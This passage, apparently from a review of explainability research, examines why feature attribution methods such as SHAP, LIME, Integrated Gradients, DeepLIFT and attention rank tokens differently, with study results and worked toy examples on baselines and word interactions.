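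The disagreement between the two SHAP methods is the most surprising, because both are supposed to approximate the same quantity. On SST-2 their mean τ is 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across sentences. Unrelated rankings of 20 tokens would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.16, so on a typical sentence the two methods agree about as little as unrelated rankings would. Neely and colleagues also tried attention flow, which is also mathematically a Shapley value. Its mean τ was 0.02 to 0.12 with Grad-SHAP and 0.12 to 0.23 with Deep-SHAP. Someone who asks for "the Shapley values" of a sentence can therefore get three rankings that have little in common.

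Even the agreement of 0.39 to 0.55 between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP is low for two such similar methods. Both collect gradients at points between the same padding baseline and text, and they differ mainly in which points they use. Some of the disagreement on DistilBERT may therefore be noise in the estimates. Neely and colleagues did not report how well a method agrees with itself when run twice, which would have shown how much of the disagreement is noise.

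On SST-2, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agree far more on the BiLSTM than on DistilBERT, with a mean τ of 0.87 compared with 0.05. They put 93% of token pairs in the same order on the BiLSTM and 52% on DistilBERT. How far two methods disagree therefore depends on the model, and a figure from one model is weak evidence about another. On the BiLSTM, agreement also drops sharply when the input is a pair of texts. DistilBERT shows no such pattern. Its average τ over the 13 method pairs is highest on MNLI (0.19) and lowest on Quora (0.09), which are both text-pair tasks.

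These results also show that whether attention is an outlier depends on the model. It is an outlier on the BiLSTM's two sentiment tasks, where τ is at least 0.44 between any two other methods but at most 0.25 between attention and any of them. Jain and Wallace's finding therefore holds for newer methods on the kind of model they tested. On DistilBERT, however, attention rollout has an average τ of 0.17 with the five attribution methods, while LIME averages only 0.11 with the other four. If poor correlation with attribution methods were a reason to reject attention on DistilBERT, it would be a stronger reason to reject LIME.

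Neely and colleagues also tested how much the models relied on their attention weights. Making all the weights equal changed the BiLSTM's accuracy by less than one percentage point on all five datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection about models that barely need attention applies to each of them. The same change lowered DistilBERT's accuracy by 18 points on MNLI and 10 on SNLI. But even on MNLI, rollout's correlation with the attribution methods was at most 0.27.

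### What a low τ can hide

Neely and colleagues give an example from SST-2 in which the average τ across all methods on DistilBERT is 0.01, which indicates almost no correlation between the rankings. But the heatmaps look fairly similar, and every method except Integrated Gradients highlights the word "technically".

As the calculation for 20 Newsgroups showed, two methods can agree on the top word of every long text and still have a τ close to zero. More generally, if two rankings of $n$ tokens share the first $m$ in the same order and are otherwise unrelated, the expected value of τ is

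$$E[\tau] = 1 - \frac{(n-m)(n-m-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For a sentence of 20 tokens, the expected τ is 0.10 if two methods agree only on the top-ranked token, 0.19 if they agree on the top two and 0.28 if they agree on the top three. The DistilBERT average of 0.13 could therefore come from methods that always agree on the most important word and on nothing else, or from methods that agree slightly about all words and often disagree about the most important one. Both cases can produce the same τ, although a reader of heatmaps would find only the second alarming.

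Another of their examples looks more like the second case. For the MNLI pair "But there are many more who still need our help" and "10,000 people still need our help", the average τ is 0.05, close to that of the first example, but this time the methods visibly highlight different words. Neely and colleagues conclude that rank correlation is a poor way to evaluate explanations, and they doubt that a single ideal ranking exists. The two examples show that rank correlation exaggerates some disagreements, but finding out how many requires a measure restricted to the top of the ranking.

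### Six measures

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first asked 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies what they would count as disagreement. All of them used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. In the interviews, 22 said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they had often run into disagreement.

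The interviewees cared most about the top features, usually the first five to ten. Of the 25 interviewees, 21 said that explanations disagree when their top features differ. Nineteen also counted a difference in sign, 18 a different order among the top features, and 16 a different order between particular features of interest, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. Almost nobody wanted to compare the scores themselves, and 24 pointed out that LIME coefficients and Shapley values are not on the same scale.

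Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The hypothetical scores for "slow but lovely film" illustrate them. The first method gave *lovely* +2.1, *slow* −0.9, *but* +0.3 and *film* +0.2. Suppose a second method gives *lovely* +1.4, *but* −0.8, *slow* −0.5 and *film* +0.1. The measures rank features by absolute score, and k is 3 here.

| Measure | What it computes | Value in the example |
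|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top-k features that both methods have in common | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both have in common and in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both have in common and with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both have in common, in the same position and with the same sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over a chosen set of features | 0.80 |
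| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs, from a chosen set, that both put in the same order | 0.83 |

The same two explanations can score 1 on one measure and 1/3 on another. Unrelated rankings also score differently on each measure. Pairwise rank agreement is Kendall's τ rescaled to $(1 + \tau)/2$ when there are no ties, so unrelated rankings score 0.5 on average. Two random rankings of $n$ features have an expected feature agreement of $k/n$ on their top $k$ features, but an expected rank agreement of only $1/n$.

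Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to an LSTM that sorts AG News texts into four topics with 91% accuracy. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input. They set k to 11, a quarter of the average text length, so two random rankings would score about 0.25 on feature agreement and 0.02 on rank agreement.

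Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs, which Krishna and colleagues describe as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. This reading is harsh because rank agreement counts a shared word only if both methods put it in the same position. If one method's top five words are A, B, C, D, E and another's are X, A, B, C, D, they share four words in the same order but have a rank agreement of zero. Feature agreement was higher. For the plain gradient and gradient × input, for example, it was 0.61, so on average they shared about seven of their top 11 words.

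The gradient-based methods correlated well with each other and less well with LIME and Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP agreed least with the rest, with rank correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a plain gradient and Kernel SHAP compute different quantities, so some disagreement between the families is expected. But LIME and Kernel SHAP are closely related, and Krishna and colleagues had checked that more copies would not have changed the scores significantly.

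They found less disagreement on tables of data about people, where models have seven to 20 features, and suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model. The plain gradient and gradient × input consistently disagreed strongly on the tables, although they were among the better-matched pairs on text. For images, agreement seemed to depend on the size of the unit being scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole segments of a picture, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 when they scored single pixels. Because the two comparisons also use different methods, they are weak evidence at best that unit size matters.

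*Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) used the same approach on text summarization. On the XSum dataset, pairwise rank agreement was highest between attention and DeepLIFT, at 0.75, but only 0.54 between LIME and attention. Unrelated rankings score 0.5 on this measure, so these scores correspond to τ values of 0.5 and 0.08, respectively. Attention is in the best-matched pair here, which again shows that the pattern found on one task carries over poorly to the next.

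### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study with 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each participant compared five pairs of explanations of a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features, such as age and number of prior offences. The two explanations in each pair were for the same prediction. In 68% of responses, participants judged that the two mostly or completely disagreed, even though Krishna and colleagues had picked, for each pair of methods, the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated best.

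Participants who saw any disagreement had to say which explanation they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time when it was an option, but gradient × input only 7% of the time. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". Most of their reasons had little to do with the model being explained. A third were about the method's theory or publication date, with newer papers considered better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Another 32% were that the explanation matched their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

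The study's best-known figure is that 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule for resolving disagreements or no way to resolve them. It comes from a closing question about everyday work, answered only by the 14 people who had met the problem in practice. Half of them had a personal rule, such as using a favourite algorithm or the package with the best documentation. Another 36% had no solution, and one of them hoped the research community could provide guidance. The remaining 14% measured faithfulness in some way. The 86% therefore represents 12 people, and the 84% from the interviews represents 21. These samples are too small to establish how common the problem is across the profession, but they suggest that experienced users have no shared method for dealing with it.

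### Choosing k for each sentence

Any top-k measure depends on k. As k approaches the length of the sentence, any two methods will agree more, because both select nearly every word. A small k can exclude a word that scores almost as high as the words selected. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens propose choosing k separately for each sentence and method. They treat the scores as a curve along the sentence and select its peaks, which are tokens that score higher than both neighbours and above the sentence average.

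They tested this on DistilBERT fine-tuned on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the words that explain each label. The methods were the plain gradient, gradient × input, two forms of integrated gradients, LIME, and Partition SHAP, a version of SHAP that masks tokens.

To compare two methods, they give a token 1 if both select it and 0.5 if only one does, and then average over all tokens that at least one method selects. If both methods select $k$ tokens and share $m$ of them, this score is

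$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{m + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2(k-m)}{2k-m} = \frac{k}{2k-m}$$

A score of 0.5 therefore means no overlap, and 1 means identical selections. At a score of 0.6, the methods share only a third of their selected tokens.

Choosing k by peaks mainly helped two methods, gradient × input and integrated gradients. The agreement of gradient × input with the other methods rose by 0.10 compared with a fixed k of 1, by 0.05 compared with k = 3, and by 0.02 compared with k = 4, which is the average number of words that people marked. The largest gain for integrated gradients was 0.04. Neither method gained compared with a fixed k above 5. According to the paper, these figures are sums over several pairs of methods, so the improvement for a single pair may be smaller.

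Some of the small gain over k = 4 would occur even if the additional tokens had no special significance, because agreement rises with the number of selected tokens. The peak rule selects an average of 7.3 tokens per sentence for integrated gradients and 4.5 for Partition SHAP. The rule is also meant to remove redundant highlights, and the number of words it selects is close to the number people marked, but it doesn't remove much of the disagreement.

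In this experiment, Partition SHAP and LIME agreed most, and every pair that included integrated gradients or gradient × input was among those that agreed least. Krishna and colleagues found the reverse for text, where the gradient-based methods agreed most closely with one another.

### Words or phrases?

Two methods may highlight the same part of a sentence but different words within it. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) gives a 13-token example about shipyard workers unloading ships. No two methods select the same four tokens, and together they select 12 of the 13. But most methods highlight at least one token in "are standing" and at least one in "are unloading".

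With the same model and methods as before, the six methods fell into two groups according to the classes of words among their top four tokens. One group contained gradient × input and both forms of integrated gradients, and the other contained Partition SHAP, LIME, the plain gradient and the human annotators. Roughly 10% of the tokens selected by the first group were punctuation, and its methods also differed from the other group in how often they selected stop words and nouns. Of 36 statistical tests between the groups, 25 showed a significant difference, while no test within a group did.

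Kamp and colleagues think the high scores for punctuation come from the methods, not the model. Nearly every input consists of two sentences, each ending in a full stop, so a full stop could hardly help the model choose a label. They suggest that some methods may locate a signal only approximately and give the score to a neighbouring token. All six rankings are for the same model, so the differences between the groups must come from the methods. It is less clear whether the high scores for full stops are errors, because a token can affect a network's output without helping to distinguish the classes.

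The contrast is clearest in phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". Kamp and colleagues examined 1,963 of these in which the plain gradient and gradient × input had each selected at least one word. The plain gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of them, and in 899 of those, gradient × input selected the determiner. If one method selects "the" and the other selects "ships", a token-level measure counts no agreement, although both methods picked out the same phrase.

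They therefore used a parser to divide the sentences into short phrases and counted a phrase as selected if the method had selected any token in it. With k chosen by peaks, average agreement rose from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for phrases. Measured by overlap, the methods shared a little over a third of their tokens and about 55% of their phrases.

Methods are more likely to agree on phrases by chance, though, because there are fewer phrases than tokens. Kamp and colleagues simulated random selections and got a baseline of 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases, so the margin over chance grew from 0.07 to 0.12. But they calculated this baseline for a fixed k of 4, while the peak rule usually selects more than four tokens. With integrated gradients, for instance, the peak rule selects 6.9 phrases per sentence, compared with 3.7 for the fixed k.

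A later table in the same paper gives a fairer comparison. For each method, the researchers shuffled the scores within each sentence, applied the peak rule again, and measured how well the original selection agreed with the shuffled one. Averaged over the six methods, this baseline is 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. Agreement between methods exceeds it by only about 0.03 in both cases, so phrases no longer have an advantage. Integrated gradients and gradient × input did even worse. Integrated gradients agreed less with every other method than with its own shuffled scores.

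Kamp and colleagues respond by raising the threshold for a peak, so that a score must exceed the average of only the positive scores. The rule then selects three to five tokens, and no method falls below its baseline. Agreement between the best-matched pair, Partition SHAP and LIME, is 0.81 for tokens and 0.83 for phrases. For gradient × input, token agreement ranges from 0.55 to 0.58, against a baseline of 0.55. Comparing phrases instead of tokens therefore adds little agreement between methods that already agree, and it doesn't make the outliers agree with the rest.

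Kamp and colleagues call gradient × input and integrated gradients unreliable on this evidence, and speculate that methods which agree with the majority are more likely to be faithful. They also note that some methods agree by design. This applies to their best pair, Partition SHAP and LIME, which both mask tokens. They tested two forms of integrated gradients, one multiplied by the token embeddings and one not, and only the second did so badly. The multiplied form is closer to the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan. Its token agreement with the other methods under the original peak rule ranged from 0.58 to 0.64, against a baseline of 0.58.

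Whether phrases are the right unit depends on the task. For finding which part of a sentence a model relied on, "the" and "ships" are practically the same answer. But in "no ships", the determiner could decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and a measure that treats the two words as equivalent would hide a difference between explanations. Kamp and colleagues raise the same concern about other tasks, where choosing a modifier instead of the main word can matter a great deal.

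### Current language models

All the detailed figures so far come from small classifiers. Comparable figures are hard to find for decoder-only models, which generate text one token at a time and include today's chatbots. Recent studies run several attribution methods on these models, but usually to see which scores best on faithfulness tests. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* does this for gradient × input, Grad-SHAP and a form of leave-one-out on six large models. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) includes Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as DistilBERT. On one faithfulness test, it reports low or even negative scores for Integrated Gradients and attention, and much higher scores for its own method. A large gap in faithfulness scores suggests that the methods rank tokens differently, but it doesn't show by how much.

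*DMDIntel* (2026) shows token rankings for two models with three to four billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. For a negative sentence, SHAP ranked "trash" first on Llama. The paper's own method placed "trash" and "unable" among its top four. SHAP and Integrated Gradients concentrated their scores on a few tokens, while the other two methods spread theirs over many more. The comparison covers only one negative sentence and one example of hate speech, so it can illustrate disagreement on such models but can't measure how much the methods disagree.

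Two studies of related problems found little agreement between some methods. *Position* (2026) tested three models trained on DNA sequences and, for each model, found low agreement among five methods, including DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LIME. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared methods that score training documents instead of input tokens. Rankings from gradient-based methods had almost no correlation with rankings from methods that compare embeddings.

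By contrast, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found moderate to strong agreement between Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The methods explained a simple classifier trained on 116 features extracted from a language model's internal activity. The result fits the pattern of high agreement on simpler models, but it is weak evidence of how the methods would rank the tokens of a prompt.

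With a generative model, unlike a classifier, measuring agreement also requires deciding whether to score the words the model has already written. When the model produces the tenth word of an answer, its input is the prompt and the previous nine words. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) distinguishes attributions that can score all of these tokens from attributions that hold the generated words fixed and score only the prompt. The same method can rank the prompt's tokens differently under the two arrangements, so a comparison between methods has to use the same arrangement for both. Until someone publishes such a comparison on a large scale, the best evidence on how far methods disagree comes from DistilBERT and even smaller LSTMs.

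## Why do the methods give different answers?

Attribution methods disagree even about functions small enough to calculate by hand. In the two examples below, each input $x_i$ is 1 if a particular word is present and 0 if it is absent. The input text contains all the words, and the baseline contains none of them. A real model receives a vector for each word instead of a single number, but the formulas work the same way. Because every input is 1, gradient × input equals the derivative in these examples, so "gradient" refers to both.

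### Two words that can replace each other

Suppose that a review contains the words "superb", "wonderful" and "film", in that order, and that the output is

$$f = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2) + 0.2\,x_3$$

ReLU, a common component of neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Either "superb" or "wonderful" alone raises the output by 1, and adding the other changes nothing. "Film" adds 0.2, so the output is 1.2 with all three words and 0 with none.

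| Method | Calculation for "superb" | superb | wonderful | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ReLU's input is −1, where ReLU is flat | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Leave-one-out | The output stays at 1.2 without the word | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Shapley value | The word adds 1 if it comes before "wonderful" and 0 if it comes after | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

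"Film" is the most important word under the first two methods and the least important under the other two. All four calculations are correct. Leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting one word, and only deleting "film" makes a difference. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide the whole rise from 0 to 1.2, most of which comes from "superb" and "wonderful". The leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.2, so they leave most of that rise unexplained.

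Neither answer is better for every purpose. An editor who wants to know which single deletion would weaken the review needs leave-one-out. But leave-one-out would badly mislead a developer who wants to know why the model rates the review as positive, because deleting both adjectives lowers the output by 1. Reviews often make the same point several times, so such redundancy is probably common in real text.

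Gradients can also miss a word that has no substitute. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of $f = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises steeply at first and then levels off, or saturates. At $x = 1$ the slope is only 0.034, although the output has risen by 0.993 since $x = 0$. Leave-one-out gives the full 0.993 because it measures a finite change instead of a local slope. It fails to credit "superb" because "wonderful" is still there, which is a different problem from saturation.

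LIME can produce either ranking of the three words. If it uses all eight masked copies of the review and multiplies a copy's weight by $w$ for each missing word, its linear model gives "superb" and "wonderful" a score of $w/(1+w)$ each and "film" a score of 0.2. When all copies count equally, $w$ is 1, so the adjectives score 0.5 each and come first. When $w$ is below 0.25, nearly complete copies count so much more than the others that "film" comes first. The user controls $w$ through the kernel width $\sigma$, so changing that one setting can reverse the ranking.

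### Words that work only together

The second example is $f = x_1^2 x_2$. Neither word has any effect alone, and together they raise the output from 0 to 1.

| Method | Calculation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $2x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2$ at the input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out | The output falls to 0 without either word | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages of $2\alpha^2$ and $\alpha^2$ along the path | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
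| Shapley value | Whichever word comes second adds 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agreed about the adjectives but now give different scores. They use the same baseline, and their scores add up to the same total, but they divide the joint effect by different rules. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) state these rules in general form in *Distributing Synergy Functions*. When the output is a product of powers, Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally among the inputs involved.

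Their example is the function $x_1^{100} x_2$, with both inputs equal to 2 and a baseline of zero. The Shapley value gives each input half of the output, while Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101. They consider the equal split unsophisticated and intuitively wrong because $x_1$ has a much larger role in the formula.

Their argument is persuasive for quantities that vary continuously, but less so for words. Raising 0 or 1 to the hundredth power changes nothing, so $x_1^{100}x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ give the same output for every text made by deleting words. The exponent matters only when a word is partly present, which never happens in a text. Integrated Gradients is therefore more informative than the Shapley value only to someone who cares how the model behaves on inputs that fall between real texts. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves conclude that the choice of method has to depend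 on the goal and context.

### How methods share out an interaction

Both examples involve an interaction, meaning that the joint effect of two words differs from the sum of their separate effects. For two words with a baseline of zero, the size of the interaction is

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

The interaction between "superb" and "wonderful" is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, leaving "film" aside, because the second adjective adds 1 less than it would have added alone. For $x_1^2x_2$ the interaction is +1. Leave-one-out gives each word its separate effect plus the whole interaction, so it counts the interaction twice, while the Shapley value adds only half the interaction to each word's separate effect. "Superb" therefore gets 1 − 1 = 0 from leave-one-out and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 from the Shapley value.

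Methods can disagree about the sign of a score for the same reason, even when both scores are true of the model. In the earlier example of "not good", the interaction is −2 − (−0.5) − 2 + 0 = −3.5, and the separate effect of "good" is 2. The word's Shapley value includes half the interaction, giving 2 − 1.75 = 0.25, so "good" counts slightly towards "positive". Its leave-one-out score includes the whole interaction, giving 2 − 3.5 = −1.5, so deleting "good" would make the model's output more positive.

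*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) extends this kind of analysis to fourteen methods. It proves that their scores are all weighted sums of the same independent and interaction effects, and that the methods differ in the weights. The paper proposes three principles for allocating these effects reasonably and uses them to judge faithfulness. Some allocation rules are easy to accept, such as giving a word no share of an interaction it plays no part in. The equal and proportional splits of $x_1^2x_2$ both obey that rule, so choosing between them requires a further decision about what "importance" should mean.

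If the model's output is a sum of separate functions of each word, there are no interactions to divide among the words. Leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values then give identical scores, provided they use the same baseline. If their exact scores differ with the same baseline, the words interact.

### What counts as a missing word

The choice of baseline can change how words are ranked even when the model has no interactions between them. Suppose a hypothetical linear model gives "film" a weight of 0.9 and "lovely" a weight of 0.5, and that 90% of reviews contain "film" and 2% contain "lovely". In a review with both words, "film" contributes 0.9 and "lovely" 0.5 if the baseline is a text with neither word. If the baseline is the average review, "film" contributes 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.09 and "lovely" contributes 0.5 × (1 − 0.02) = 0.49. "Film" now ranks below "lovely" because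 it appears in most reviews, so its presence does little to distinguish this review from the average.

When words interact, the choice of baseline can reduce one word's score to zero. For $f = x_1x_2$ with both inputs at 1, Integrated Gradients gives each input 0.5 if the baseline is (0, 0). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* moves the baseline to (1, 0), and the scores become 0 and 1 because only the second input changes along the path from the baseline to the input.

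Shapley values have a related problem, because they depend on the choice of $v$. It can be defined by replacing missing words with something fixed or drawn at random, or by averaging over the words that usually accompany the remaining ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two versions agree only if features are independent, and cites a result that they can differ by an arbitrary factor when two features are perfectly correlated.

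Suppose a classifier reads only the word "Francisco", in a collection of texts where "San" and "Francisco" always occur together. If missing words are replaced with padding, "San" gets a Shapley value of zero. If they are instead filled in from the remaining words, either word is enough to recover the other, so the two get equal scores. This gives half the credit to a word the classifier ignores, which is acceptable if the explanation is supposed to describe the texts the classifier usually receives as well as the classifier, but not if it is supposed to describe the classifier alone. Describing the classifier alone seems more appropriate for faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg use the word.

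*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) shows a similar effect on a fine-tuned BERT model, which labelled "plot is fun but confusing" negative. The paper treats the following as the faithful ranking of the words, from most to least support for that label: "confusing", "plot", "but", "is", "fun". It estimated Shapley values by replacing missing words either at random or conditionally on the rest of the sentence. Both methods identified "confusing" and "fun" as the most influential words, but they usually misplaced "plot" and "but". Drawing more samples did not correct this, so the replacements were probably responsible. How serious the error is depends on whether one accepts the paper's reference ranking, which is only one definition of the right answer.

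Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that existing methods generally ignore the baseline and often give imprecise or wrong interpretations as a result. They identify the baseline implied by each of several gradient-based methods and want to judge attributions by the error between the scores and the quantity they are meant to explain. Making the baseline explicit is sensible. But if the scores are meant to explain the total change in output from the baseline, this test only checks completeness, meaning that the scores sum to that change. It can't determine which baseline to use or how to divide the change among the inputs. For $x_1^2x_2$, the error is zero whether the shares are (2/3, 1/3) or (1/2, 1/2).

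### Scores without a sign

Attention weights and gradient norms cannot distinguish a word that supports the predicted class from one that opposes it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a review containing both "good service" and "horrible garbage". A model labelled the review negative, but raw attention could only give both phrases positive weights.

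To measure how often this matters, they took the token with the largest absolute score in each input, removed or masked it, and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction implied by the score's sign. They counted a violation when it didn't, for example when removing a token with a positive score raised the confidence. The table gives the share of inputs with a violation for raw attention and for three products of attention and its gradient. VQA is a dataset of questions about images.

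| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × absolute value of the gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

Removing the token with the most attention made the model more confident on 31% of the Yelp reviews. Liu and colleagues attribute these violations largely to attention weights having no sign, and adding a sign does reduce them. But multiplying attention by the absolute value of the gradient, which also gives unsigned scores, reduces them at least as much. Much of the improvement must therefore come from choosing a different top token, one more likely to support the prediction.

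The test also uses leave-one-out as its standard, since it removes one token and measures the change in output. A violation is therefore a disagreement in sign with leave-one-out. A method that gave "good" its Shapley value of 0.25 in "not good" would disagree with leave-one-out about that word's sign, but its score would not be wrong. The criticism still holds for attention, because attention weights are positive whatever effect the word has. It is less clear what a violation means for methods with signed scores, such as Integrated Gradients, which had a violation rate of 4% on one model and 23% on another.

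Even with signed scores, the ranking depends on whether researchers rank by signed or absolute values, as the film review showed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes this choice in a ten-item checklist of what studies should report.

### Scores for different outputs

The same checklist asks for the exact output being explained, because a logit and a probability can lead to different rankings. With two classes, the gradient of the probability $p$ of "positive" is

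$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(\nabla z_{+} - \nabla z_{-})$$

where $z_{+}$ and $z_{-}$ are the logits for "positive" and "negative". Imagine one word with a slope of 1 for both logits and another with a slope of 0.5 for the "positive" logit and 0 for the other. If the output is the "positive" logit, the first word scores twice as high as the second. If the output is the probability, the first word scores 0, because it raises both classes equally. With $p$ at 0.88, the second scores about 0.05. A comparison between a method applied to logits and a method applied to probabilities therefore mixes a difference between methods with a difference between outputs.

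### Is the baseline the main cause?

Of all these causes, Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, consider different baselines the main one. They sort methods into four groups by what the scores measure:

- the output's sensitivity to small changes (the plain gradient and SmoothGrad);
- contributions relative to a fixed reference, usually zero (gradient × input);
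- contributions relative to a reference that the user chooses (Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT);
- contributions relative to the average prediction (Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP).

They then simulated tables of data in which the outcome was a sum of separate effects plus noise, so they knew the true effect of every variable. In one experiment, they trained 200 small networks on data with 12 variables. For each variable, they correlated the true effect with each method's score across 1,000 test cases. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and both SHAP methods matched the true effects closely, but the plain gradient's correlations for continuous variables scattered around zero. This is expected, because the slope of a linear effect is the same in every case and does not reflect how the effect varies.

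The plain gradient did much better in another experiment, where only half of 20 variables affected the outcome and the methods had to identify them by placing them in the top ten for each case. For linear effects and for categorical variables, the gradient separated the two halves almost perfectly. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did noticeably worse with the average as their reference. An important variable can have an average value in a particular case, and its contribution relative to the average is then close to zero. A method can therefore be nearly useless for measuring how much a variable contributed to a particular prediction but excellent for showing whether the model uses that variable at all.

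Koenen and Wright argue that the high correlations contradict the idea of a disagreement problem, but a correlation computed separately for each variable ignores any constant difference between two methods. If one method's scores for a variable are always 2 higher than another's, the correlation is still 1, yet the variable can rank first in every case under one method and last under the other. On COMPAS, the data about criminal defendants, they found high correlations for each variable across most methods but poor agreement on the ranking of variables within each case. That poor agreement matters for heatmaps, because their readers see only the ranking within one text.

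The simulations also leave out interactions and correlated features, as Koenen and Wright acknowledge. When a model is a sum of separate effects, several of the methods must agree once they share a baseline, so the design excludes interactions, one of the main alternative explanations for the disagreement. Interactions are common in text. In the experiment by Neely and colleagues, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT used the same padding baseline but still agreed poorly on DistilBERT. Different baselines may explain most of the disagreement on simple tabular data, but they can't explain the disagreement in that experiment.

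### When is disagreement informative?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* goes furthest in arguing that the methods answer different questions. It holds that a disagreement between two methods tells us about the model only to the extent that they share a value function, a baseline, a path and a distribution of perturbations, and that otherwise the disagreement reflects those choices rather than the model.

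This is a useful warning, but the full list of conditions is too strict, because two exact methods that share every choice on it will often be the same method. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value use different sets of perturbations, yet the difference between their scores, (0, 0, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), shows that two words are interchangeable. That conclusion requires only that both methods use the same output, baseline and way of replacing missing words. Results for real models also suggest that disagreement can be informative. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agreed far more on the BiLSTM than on DistilBERT, and since their definitions were the same for both models, the definitions alone can't explain the difference.

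A harder test is whether two calculations agree when they are meant to estimate the same quantity. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran Kernel SHAP repeatedly on the same texts and BERT models, replacing missing words with padding every time and changing only the random seed. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between two runs, over 500 texts from each dataset.

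| Estimator | Yelp reviews | MNLI | Seconds per Yelp review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 0.24 | 3 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 0.52 | 33 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 0.76 | 123 |
| Averaging over 25 random word orders | 0.84 | 0.75 | 184 |

With 200 samples, two runs of Kernel SHAP on the same Yelp review shared on average only one of their top five tokens. Both runs estimate the same quantity, so their disagreement is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of samples grows and reveals nothing about the model. Yang and colleagues found that rankings are less stable for longer texts, and suggest that this is because a small sample is likely to miss influential combinations of words. A study that compares Kernel SHAP with another method on long reviews could therefore report a large disagreement that would also appear between two runs of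 Kernel SHAP.

Other errors do not shrink with more computation. Suppose a network has a single unit, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, where each input is 1 if its word is present and the baseline is zero. The output is 2 with both words, 1 with the first word alone and 0 otherwise, so the exact Shapley values are 3/2 and 1/2. DeepLIFT divides the change in output, 2, by the change in the unit's input, 3, and gets 4/3 and 2/3. Deep-SHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over baselines, so with this one baseline it gives the same scores however long it runs. This example contradicts a statement in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that Deep-SHAP is exact for linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline.

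Grad-SHAP has a similar limitation. With more samples, it converges on Integrated Gradients averaged over its baselines. For $x_1^2x_2$ with a baseline of zero, this attributes 2/3 of the output to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$, whereas the Shapley values are 1/2 each. The near-zero agreement between Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP on DistilBERT is therefore less surprising than their names suggest, since both are meant to approximate Shapley values but neither is guaranteed to converge on them.

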